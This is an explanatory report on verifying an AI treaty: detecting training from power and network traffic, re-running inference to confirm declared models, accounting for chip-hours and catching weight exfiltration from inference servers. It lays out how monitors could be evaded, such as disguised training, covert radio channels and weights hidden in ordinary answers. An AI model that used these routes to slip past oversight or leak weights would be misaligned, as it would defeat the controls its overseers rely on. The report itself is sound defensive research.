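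## Telling training from inference at a declared site

On-chip logs depend on secure hardware that may be years away. Until then, inspectors at a declared site can ask the simpler question of whether its chips are training a model at all. The MIRI draft restricts training and mostly permits inference, so a reliable answer would give the CTB most of the information it wants. Inspectors could get that answer without seeing anyone's weights or data.

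Article VII requires parties to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared site. Besides on-chip mechanisms and re-execution, the CTB may use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It may also restrict how the chips operate, to make training impractical as well as detectable.

Inspectors and cameras can confirm that the chips, cables and sensors are in place and unaltered, though they cannot see what a chip is computing. These checks matter because a hidden cable or a doctored power meter would defeat most other methods. Scher and colleagues find precedents in the nuclear industry. The US regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Under the draft, foreign inspectors would have less access to sensitive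 sites, such as military data centers, and verification there would rely more on automated methods.

### Power and heat

When many chips train a model, they all compute at once, pause to exchange results, and then begin the next step together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, with power falling roughly 30% during each exchange. Inference has no such cycle, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes its power swings as random.

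Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It needs only a meter on the site's power supply that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight kinds of disguise they tested, the most effective escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small experiment it required 93% more computation to train a model equally well.

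These results are promising but come from simulated data, and nobody has checked the inference part of the simulation against real measurements. The detector also responds to any regular schedule, so some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, could trigger it.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured individual chips in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises when the classifier had not seen them before. The inspected party also controls the hardware that produces the readings, so inspectors would need some guarantee that nobody had falsified them.

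In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make it harder to disguise training as inference. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were doing permitted work, and record the chips' power draw as a signature. Afterwards they would only compare new readings with that signature. A party hiding training would then have to imitate a specific pattern, which is harder than making training look vaguely like inference.

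In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on a single Nvidia H200 with a current sensor clamped to its power cable. The check learned only from recordings of permitted work, yet flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The check can fail, sometimes without warning, if the recordings it learned from are incomplete or corrupt.

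One false alarm every 8.8 hours is an excellent rate for one chip, but a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms at the same time. That would work for finding large training runs but would miss small ones.

Measuring a chip's heat adds little information beyond its power draw, because nearly all the power it draws turns into heat. A thermal camera is mainly useful as a check on the power meter.

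None of these methods measures how much training has taken place, although the treaty's limits are expressed in FLOP. A power meter can't fill the gap on its own, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a meter would fail to rule out. In the worst case, on Nvidia A100 chips, it came to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. (It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format.)

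Under the most favourable restrictions, which included re-executing the declared work, the share of compute that could be hidden fell to 5.9%. That is a large improvement, but if the same share held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden compute could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

### Why training needs faster connections

Network traffic separates training from inference more clearly than power does. A developer training a large model usually runs many copies of it at once, each on different data. At every step, each copy produces a gradient, which lists one adjustment for each weight. The copies have to combine their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models. Each copy of a 100-billion-weight model would therefore send and receive about 200 gigabytes per step.

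Copies doing inference don't need to exchange anything with each other. Each one receives text and returns text, at about two bytes per token.

| Case | Training traffic | Inference traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, groups of 128 chips (calculated by Scher and Thiergart) | 131 GB per second | 85 KB per second | 1.5 million |
| Small models on four A100s (measured by Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | about 1 GB per second | about 10 KB per second | 100,000 |

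The measurements come from Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher.

An interconnect limit exploits this difference. Inspectors divide the chips into groups called pods. Chips within a pod can communicate at full speed, but the connections between pods carry only enough data for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 chips and a limit of one megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, in each direction. They assumed that better methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second, and set the limit roughly 100 times lower to make training prohibitively slow. The limit still allows the 85 kilobytes per second that inference needs.

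The method needs no new chips or access to code. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch between fast and slow modes, which cameras and inspectors could monitor, and perhaps metal enclosures to block hidden radio links. They think this could be ready in less than two years.

If a pod's bandwidth were capped at one megabit per second, copying Llama 3.1 405B into it would take 75 days. One proposal is to allow fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, so that models can be loaded.

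### Tests of interconnect limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a software version and tested it on two servers with two A100s each. They recommend a threshold of 1 to 10 megabits per second. Text and video generation stayed well below the upper end, while image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, or 5.6 megabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would have slowed image generation even on this four-GPU cluster.

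They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which the copies combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. But each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which was easy to distinguish from inference.

The experiment supports the basic idea but says little about security. The monitoring software ran on the inspected party's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version trivially easy to falsify. They also leave several questions open:

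- whether the results hold on realistic hardware, with many more chips and faster connections;
- whether the limits would stop LoRA, a form of post-training that adjusts only a small fraction of the weights and so creates less traffic;
- whether they would stop post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores;
- how much a party could achieve by training inside a single pod, where the limits do not apply.

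The last question is serious for a treaty as strict as the MIRI draft. At full theoretical speed, one pod of 128 H100s would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in nine days and the training ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, without sending any gradients to another pod. To keep a pod below the post-training cap for a year, inspectors would have to limit it to three chips, which could barely hold the invented model. Pods of 128 chips are much better suited to enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

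### Limits on speed and precision

Article VII also lets the CTB restrict the chips' arithmetic speed, their memory bandwidth or the precision of their numbers. Limiting arithmetic speed could work because it would slow training more than text generation. Training depends heavily on fast arithmetic, whereas chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. However, the limit would also slow the reading of long prompts, which requires a lot of arithmetic, and the owner could compensate by training for longer.

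The precision limits in the draft are meant to distinguish AI from other work, not training from inference. AI models usually run on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while many scientific simulations need 64-bit ones. If a site claimed to be forecasting the weather, inspectors could restrict its chips to high-precision arithmetic, which would make them much slower at AI. This wouldn't help at a site that openly runs AI models, since training and inference can use the same number formats.

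### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, which blurs the distinction that all these methods rely on.

Scher and Thiergart accept that training could become mostly inference. They say the limits would have to change as AI develops, and concede that some developments might make the limits ineffective. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call for research into whether reinforcement learning under such limits could make a model significantly more capable, and recommend combining the limits with other checks. The MIRI draft lets the CTB update its methods and makes it responsible for developing better ones.

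This is a reasonable way to keep the rules current, but it doesn't solve the technical problem. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 about a possible future, and reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of building frontier models.

### Switching the chips off

If the CTB decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance, Article VII requires the party to power off the chips and inspectors to keep verifying that they are off. This state is by far the easiest to verify. Inspectors can check the power supply, account for backup generators and use thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart believe such a shutdown could be ready to use within a year.

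Shutting down the chips could cause enormous disruption, because businesses and critical services may depend on them. Cutting power to a whole building would also stop any ordinary computers inside, which is one reason to keep AI chips separate from other hardware, as Article V calls for. Frequent shutdowns would give countries less reason to join the treaty.

Scher and colleagues treat shutdown as a real possibility. They expect that current chips would need either to be monitored continuously on site or to stay off until the technology matures. The rule at least puts the burden of poor verification on the party being inspected, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

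### What the methods would show of an acquired model

A party that runs a stolen model at a declared site would pass these tests, because the tests check for inference and the party is doing inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that interconnect limits cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's.

Power signatures might do slightly better, because inspectors record them for particular permitted work, and an undeclared model might draw power differently. Kimpson's experiment used the same small model design for all the AI work, so it doesn't show whether the check would detect a substituted model. If the stolen model was already running when inspectors recorded the signature, its power draw would be included in the permitted signature.

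Interconnect limits could also help indirectly, because every model has to enter a pod through the fast connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server the verifier trusts, which would check that the weights were allowed before releasing them to the pod. They propose this to control exceptions to the limit, but it would also let inspectors record each model as it was loaded. To recognise a stolen model, inspectors would need methods for identifying it.

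Substantial post-training is more likely to attract attention. If the party spread the work over many pods, it would produce heavy traffic between them and probably a regular pattern in the power supply. A short run inside one pod would produce neither sign outside that pod, so inspectors would have to rely on sensors close to the chips. Detecting training would not prove a violation, because the draft allows runs below 10²² FLOP without permission. Inspectors would also have to determine the run's size, and they could do so without learning that the original model was stolen.

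The CTB also could not use the shutdown rule against a model just because it was stolen. The rule applies when inspectors cannot rule out prohibited activities, and running an acquired model is rarely prohibited.

Scher and colleagues think creating a new model is much easier to detect than dangerous use of an old one, and they are unsure how hard it would be to monitor inference. AI companies already monitor their users for attempts to make biological weapons, for example, but it is unclear how much they miss. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring inference to become harder and more expensive as models improve, and perhaps impossible.

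## Checking which model a declared site is running

A stolen model at a declared site passes every test for inference, so to find it, inspectors need records that tie each output to the model that produced it. In every design that keeps such records, the inspected party declares which model it runs, and inspectors rerun that model on a sample of the prompts the site processed. If the answers don't match, either the declaration is false or something has malfunctioned.

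### What inspectors have to establish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals. Inspectors have to confirm that:

- the party produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says;
- those models, data and code follow the rules, which inspectors would check largely through evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do);
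- the declarations account for all large-scale computing at known sites;
- the party has no large unknown sites.

Suppose a party has declared an approved model but secretly serves some users with a stolen one. If it passes off the stolen model's answers as the approved model's, inspectors who re-run the approved model will get different answers. If it leaves those answers out of its declarations, its chips will have run for longer than the declared work can explain. It could move the stolen model to another site, but it would have to keep that site hidden. If it declared the stolen model, it would have to produce a training history for it, provided the treaty requires one for every model in large-scale use.

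A party that cheats will choose whichever of these routes inspectors check worst. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the party would use a hidden site, and the system's overall chance of catching it would be about 20%. Hidden chips are the obvious choice for a small operation, since a copy of the hypothetical model needs only three chips.

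The scheme may also miss small deployments. Baker and colleagues designed it for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They expect smaller deployments to fall within the margin of error of methods such as power metering, though network taps and features built into the chips might still reveal them.

A network tap is a device that records the data passing between chips or servers. Engineers could add taps to existing data centers, but the amount of data is a serious problem. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the data center's most advanced hardware. Confirming from the recordings that the chips did only the declared work is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

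### From a network tap to a verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, avoids most of this traffic. The chips form pods of a few hundred, and the exchanges between chips stay inside the pod. The taps record only the link through which prompts, answers and files enter and leave. The system would work as follows:

1. A prompt enters the pod through the monitored link, and the answer leaves the same way.
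2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic without interpreting its content.
3. An optical splitter sends the signed hashes to both sides. The inspected party recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The party keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The party must bring the matching data, the model and its settings into an isolated group of computers inside its own data center.
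6. At least three computers, which the party, the verifier and a third party have each supplied from sources they trust, check the data against the hashes and run the model again.
7. The same computers check whether the model is on the approved list and whether its use was permissible.
8. If they agree, they release a minimal verdict to both sides.

A party that can't produce data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the repeated run gives a different output, the party may have lied about the model or its settings, or the equipment may have failed. If the three computers produce different results, they release no verdict, and an investigation begins.

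The design is elaborate because neither side trusts the other's chips. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. An optical splitter contains no electronics. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope.

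Re-running a large model still takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a small, trusted computer supervise an untrusted AI chip. The trusted computer gives the chip the prompt and the model, but not the answer the party claims to have got, and then compares the two answers itself. A compromised chip therefore could not simply return the expected answer.

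### Why the same model can give different answers

This whole procedure assumes that an honest party's model will give the same answer twice. Ordinary inference often doesn't, for several reasons.

Some of the variation is deliberate, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. The party can make these choices repeatable by recording the random seed. Other variation comes from processing many users' prompts together in a batch. Some models route each token to one of several specialised parts, and if a part is at capacity, the token may go elsewhere, so one user's answer can depend on what other users asked. Inspectors can account for this by re-running the whole batch.

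The hardest variation to control comes from rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A model performs billions of additions for every token, and different software or a different batch size can change their order. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, after which the answers diverge.

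Baker and colleagues suggest making the arithmetic exact by running models on integers, whose sums don't depend on order as long as the numbers stay within range. This would restrict how companies run their models, so Cankaya prefers to record the conditions and reproduce the rounding. The party would log the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divides the model among chips, the software versions and the number of prompts in each batch. Only the number of prompts changes during normal operation.

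Cankaya has shown that this works for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. Cankaya's paper on the method, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), describes software that imitates the chip's arithmetic, including a four-gigabyte table of the chip's exact result for every possible input to one function, so the inspectors don't need an AI chip.

Some of Nvidia's software can be imitated exactly even though it is closed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reconstructed the order of operations in Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in inference. The reconstruction matched the library's results bit for bit in 100% of comparisons on three types of Nvidia chip.

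Another option is to tolerate differences small enough to be ordinary numerical noise. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier runs the declared model over the recorded prompt and answer, scores the discrepancy, and tests whether noise could explain it or whether the provider used the wrong weights, a lower precision or different settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops similar estimates of normal variation as a defence against theft, and tests them on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights.

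Exact matching is better for a treaty than a statistical test, because any tolerated difference leaves room to cheat. It should also produce very few false alarms. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. One found at most one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other found at most thirty. If the higher rate held for AI chips, a site with 10,000 chips would have one error about every four and a half months, and inspectors would rarely happen to sample the affected answer. A statistical test that wrongly failed one honest answer in 10,000 would, at 10,000 checks a day, raise one false alarm a day on average.

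The more a stolen model differs from the declared one, the more easily either method exposes it. If two unrelated models, given the same text and seed, choose the same next token 90% of the time, the chance that they agree on all 300 tokens of an answer is about 2 in 100 trillion. A single check would therefore be enough to tell them apart. But a lightly modified copy of an approved model might agree with the original on 99.9% of tokens, and would then reproduce 74% of such answers exactly. Cankaya suggests that the party also record hashes or summaries of the model's intermediate calculations, which would help distinguish near-identical models.

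### Would a system that catches forbidden uses catch unapproved models?

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or help with a biological weapon. Cankaya claims in the draft that a system able to detect this could also detect an unapproved model or secret training. If so, a treaty would not need a separate mechanism for acquired models.

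A footnote limits the claim to verification that re-runs the computation. Without this condition, the claim would be false, because software that only scans answers for weapons advice might catch every forbidden use without revealing which model wrote the answers.

With re-execution, the claim is sound for the answers that inspectors check, and it may even understate what the system can do. Deciding whether an answer helps with a forbidden purpose takes judgement, and Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to do much of this work. Commenters on the LessWrong forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that these agents would raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could hide among them until the verifier learned to ignore alarms. Checking a model against a list of approved models doesn't require that judgement, so the check for unapproved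 models could work well even if the check for forbidden uses failed.

The claim is weaker for answers that inspectors don't check. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day. If inspectors re-run 10,000 of those requests and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% broke the rules, which could still be about five million requests a day. The table shows the chance of catching at least one answer from a stolen model at this rate of checking.

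| Requests to the stolen model per day | Chance in a day | In a week | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 4% | 88% |
| 255,000 (the average load of three chips) | 14% | 65% | almost 100% |

Sampling requests would probably soon reveal a copy of the invented model in constant use, but it would probably miss one that an intelligence agency used for only a thousand carefully chosen questions a day. Checking more requests would help, as would sampling more heavily from customers or projects that already look suspicious.

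The figures depend on every answer crossing a tap. Cankaya would use shielding, power-line filters and jamming to suppress hidden channels such as radio signals, and thinks engineers could realistically keep these channels below kilobits per second, though not at zero. At two bytes per token, one kilobit per second could carry about 60 tokens a second. At that rate, a stolen model could work on a problem inside the pod for a week and then send out a one-page summary in eight seconds.

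Getting the model into the pod would be much harder. At one kilobit per second, the invented model's 200 gigabytes would take about 50 years to arrive, so the party would have to send the file through the monitored link or have stored it before monitoring began. If it used the link, the tap would hash the file along with all other traffic, and the party would have to pass it off as something else. For files already in storage, Cankaya suggests filling all of the pod's memory and disks with random data and then asking for random pieces, because a machine that returns every piece in time has no room for a hidden model.

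A commenter pointed out that the design fails if a party can build data centers the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that chip tracking was a very important problem but treated it as out of scope.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Sampling the answers can't reveal work that produces no recorded answer. To find such work, inspectors have to compare the computing a site could have done with the computing it has declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe three ways to do it.

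The simplest counts the hours for which the chips were on, then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (theoretical FLOP per chip-hour × share of theoretical speed achieved)

Take a site with 1,000 H100s that run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The party declares that an approved 100-billion-weight model processed 4.6 trillion tokens, which takes 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors have re-run a sample of the work and estimate that it achieves 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. The calculation is then

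9.2 × 10²³ / (990 × 10¹² × 3,600 × 0.4) ≈ 645,000 chip-hours

About 75,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That equals 104 chips running all month, enough to run 34 copies of a stolen model of the same size.

The result depends heavily on the 40%. If the party's engineers had secretly reached 50%, the declared work would have taken only 516,000 chip-hours, leaving 204,000 for other purposes. Inspectors could assume 50% from the start, but then an honest party that achieved 40% could not explain a fifth of its chips' time. Baker and colleagues recommend a demanding but realistic estimate, and technical help for parties that fall short of it. They note that actual use of a chip's capacity ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

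Their second method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated a 5.9% margin for their most favourable case. Even at that margin, 59 of the example site's chips could do hidden work, enough to run 19 copies of the stolen model. The third method checks whether the chips' power or traffic signatures match the declared work.

A party could also inflate its declarations to cover the stolen model's chip time. It could declare the same work twice, or submit a program full of unnecessary operations that it never ran. Inspectors can look for duplicates fairly easily. Baker and colleagues consider unnecessary operations harder to detect, because inspectors would have to show that part of a complicated program has no purpose.

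Compute accounting is best at finding large-scale use of a stolen model. To find only a few copies, inspectors would have to rely on sampled answers and memory checks.

### If the holder declares the acquired model as its own

All of these methods detect differences between what a party declares and what it runs. A party can remove this difference by putting the stolen model on the approved list under a new name. Every repeated run will then match and every chip-hour will be accounted for, so the system will correctly certify that the site is running only approved models.

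Whether a party could get a stolen model approved depends on what it must submit. Cankaya describes several possible rules. One would require the model to pass a standard set of evaluations. A stolen model could pass as easily as any other, since the evaluations test its behaviour and not its origin. A stricter rule would require developers to report their models during training and submit hashes of every checkpoint and its training data to an independent body. A thief who obtained only the finished model would not have these training records.

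| What a party must submit | What happens if it declares an acquired model as its own | Could inspectors identify the source? |
|---|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the weights | The system records the model but doesn't flag it | Only if the developer has registered an identical file |
| A fingerprint and evaluation results | The same, unless the model seems too capable for its declared training | As above |
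| A training transcript | Inspectors flag it if the transcript is missing or fails their checks | Not from the transcript alone |
| Hashes of checkpoints, submitted during training | Inspectors flag it if the hashes are missing, unless the party can claim that the model is older than the rule | Not from the hashes alone |
| Weights for comparison with other developers' models | Inspectors flag a close match | Yes, if the original developer takes part |

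A fingerprint requires much less of the party than a transcript, yet it can do more to identify the model's source. If the fingerprint matches another developer's entry, that suggests the model came from that developer, whereas a missing transcript shows only that the party can't prove it trained the model. But a thief can easily defeat an ordinary hash, so inspectors would need to compare the weights themselves or use a more robust kind of fingerprint.

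The order of registration could also mislead inspectors. If the developer is based in a country outside the agreement, or has kept its model secret, the thief may register first. The register would then list the thief as the model's owner, and the developer could look like the thief if it registered later.

A secret partner could get around the rule on checkpoints by sending the recipient each checkpoint during training, so that the recipient could submit the hashes as its own. As with a borrowed transcript, inspectors could check whether the recipient's chips had done the training. At 40% of theoretical speed, training the invented model would take the entire example site nearly six months.

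Evaluations might provide a further clue. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's checkpoints improve with training at the rate that scaling laws predict. Inspectors could extend this check to finished models and ask about any that performed far better than their declared training should allow. Such a result would not prove theft, because scaling laws are imprecise, as Baker and colleagues warn, and the party might really have found a better training method.

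The strict rules would also probably take effect last. In reply to a comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya suggests starting with checks on inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. Until then, a party could declare a stolen model with little risk, because inspectors would have no reliable way to test the model's claimed history.

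### A neutral place to compare models

To trace a stolen model to its owner, someone has to bring two rivals' weights to the same place. Cankaya's isolated computers are a poor place for this because they are inside the inspected party's data center. An American company would have to send its most valuable model to the Chinese site where it suspected a copy was running, and a Chinese company that suspected an American site would have to do the same.

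*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a more suitable arrangement: a shared data center, verified by both sides and possibly on neutral ground, that could run tests on confidential data without revealing it. It is meant for checking compliance with rules on development and deployment in general, but it could also compare a developer's weights with a suspect's and release only the result. Each side would still have to let its weights leave its own facilities, which Cankaya's design deliberately avoids.

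Harack and colleagues also discuss hardware that would report the fingerprint of the model loaded on it, and chips that would need a licence to run a particular model. They call both speculative and consider them mainly for AI-equipped weapons and other mobile devices. A fingerprint from the hardware would be more direct evidence than a repeated run, because inspectors would not have to infer the model from its answers. Like any other fingerprint, though, it would not show whether the party had falsely declared where the model came from.

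### What exists so far

| Component | Already built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and defence networks use commercial taps; the Frankfurt exchange has used 60 devices | Simple, fixed-function taps whose output rival states can check |
| Re-running inference | Exact imitation of a 4-billion-weight model; statistical tests on models of up to 30 billion | Fast versions for frontier models, and an equivalent for training |
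| Isolated evaluation | Devices for nuclear inspections that release only a pass or fail | The three-computer version for AI, and attempts to break it |
| Memory checks | Early experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design | A way to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by response time |
| Compute accounting | Small experiments and simulations with power measurements | Reliable estimates of how efficiently chips can do the declared work |

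Cankaya also keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback that would make the isolated computers unnecessary. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything about the secret data used in it. A party could use one to prove that an answer came from its declared model, without showing the weights to any foreign machine. Researchers have done this for models with 13 billion weights, and each pass of the model takes about 13 minutes to prove on one Nvidia A100. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could check about 11,000 requests a day. But the proofs use integers and can't yet reproduce the rounding of ordinary inference, and the leading methods require the model's architecture to be public.

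Estimates of when a full system could be ready differ widely. Cankaya wants a system that inspectors could install within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers can already supply. This is a design requirement, not a forecast, and the draft does not settle how to install the taps securely or what rival states should do when a check fails. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The longer estimate seems more realistic because most of the parts have only been tested separately, and not against anyone trying to hide a model.

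## Detecting the theft or transfer itself

Copying model weights requires no AI chips or training, so chip registers, power meters and training logs would not detect a theft as it happens. None of the inspections in the MIRI draft is designed to detect one either. The closest available methods come from ordinary computer security. A developer would use them to protect its own models, and a treaty could require them or adapt them.

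### Checking a server's answers for stolen weights

A developer can keep its stored weights offline, but a server that answers customers needs a copy of them and has to send data out. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers for an accomplice posing as a customer to collect.

Their defence relies on re-execution, as do the checks on which model a site is running. The developer logs every prompt and answer, and the random seed used to generate the answers. An isolated server then runs a trusted copy of the model on a random sample of the logs and checks, token by token, whether an uncompromised server would have produced the same answers.

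When the sampling seed is known, an honest server has little choice about which tokens it outputs. In the experiments, rounding differences left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions. An intruder who changed tokens at other positions would risk detection, so a careful one could hide very little stolen data in the output.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. They calculated the most data that any intruder could get past the check. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. If the same limit held for a one-terabyte model whose server sends out a terabyte a day, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of one. They did not stage any thefts, so they report no detection rate.

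The paper gives the per-token false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. At 1%, almost every honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one false alarm, while at 0.01% about one answer in 20 would. Rinberg and colleagues let the developer decide how many suspicious tokens justify an investigation.

The check takes fairly little compute because a model can process a finished answer all at once, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer token by token. The developer also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of answers carried stolen data, a sample of 12,460 would have a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them, however many answers the service sends.

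The defence works only if the logs are complete, the intruder cannot choose the seeds or predict which answers the developer will check, and the checking server is secure. A skilled intruder would try to break these conditions. Rinberg and colleagues aim mainly for the fourth level of a five-level security scale, which would probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. Only the fifth level could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations, and stealing a rival's frontier model may well be a top priority.

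### An alarm that can run indefinitely

If a developer checks answers continuously, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day will raise one about every 100 days, but a much stricter test may miss a patient thief whose individual answers look almost normal. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this by accumulating evidence across answers.

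They first measure how often an honest server's answers contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning a token that differs from the expected one at a point where the model's choice was not close. The monitor then starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each new answer, multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. λ sets how strongly the score reacts, and the monitor chooses it before seeing the answer.

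Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For a server with mismatches in exactly 10% of its answers, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 to at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm at 200 and allow another 0.5% for an unlucky initial measurement, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 1%. Their monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a close choice.

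The monitor was tested on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each. When the thief didn't know the seeds, it detected every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seeds was much harder to catch.

| Model | Leak rates tested (bits per token) | Streams detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
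| Qwen3-32B | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The last two models route each token to a few of many specialised parts. On honest servers, their output differed from the expected tokens three to four times as often as that of the other two models, which makes theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the routing causes this but have tested too few models to be sure. Exact re-execution, which Cankaya has demonstrated on a small model, would help by eliminating mismatches from honest servers.

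The missed leaks are very slow. The file for the invented 100-billion-weight model contains 1.6 trillion bits, so sending it at 0.03 bits per token would take about 53 trillion tokens. A thief who received every answer from a service that handled 17 billion requests a day, at 300 tokens each, would have that many in ten days, but one who received one answer in a thousand would need 28 years. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could still escape. This is serious if one of them is the key to an encrypted backup of the weights.

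They also tried an alarm based on the earlier classifier by Rinberg and colleagues. In tests with thieves who didn't know the seeds, it missed every thief and raised a false alarm on every honest stream used for comparison. These tests are a little harsh on the classifier, because the earlier paper had not specified when to raise an alarm, and the version they tested raised one after a single bad token. The new guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those in the initial measurement, so the developer has to repeat that measurement whenever either changes substantially.

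### Limiting how much data can leave

Model weights take up far more space than text, so a developer can limit outgoing data enough to obstruct a thief without affecting customers. A site with 100 H100-equivalents, running the invented model at full theoretical speed, generates half a million tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is one megabyte per second, and there is little reason for the site to send more. An ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry 1,250 times as much.

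The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the rate at which the thief can send it:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 200 GB using the whole limit | Time using 0.5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1 terabyte per day | 5 hours | 40 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 2.3 days | 15 months |

A thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for customers' answers, and the developer should notice that quickly. The last column combines the limit with output checking, assuming the checking works as well as in Rinberg and colleagues' best result. It applies only if the connection carries nothing but answers the developer might check.

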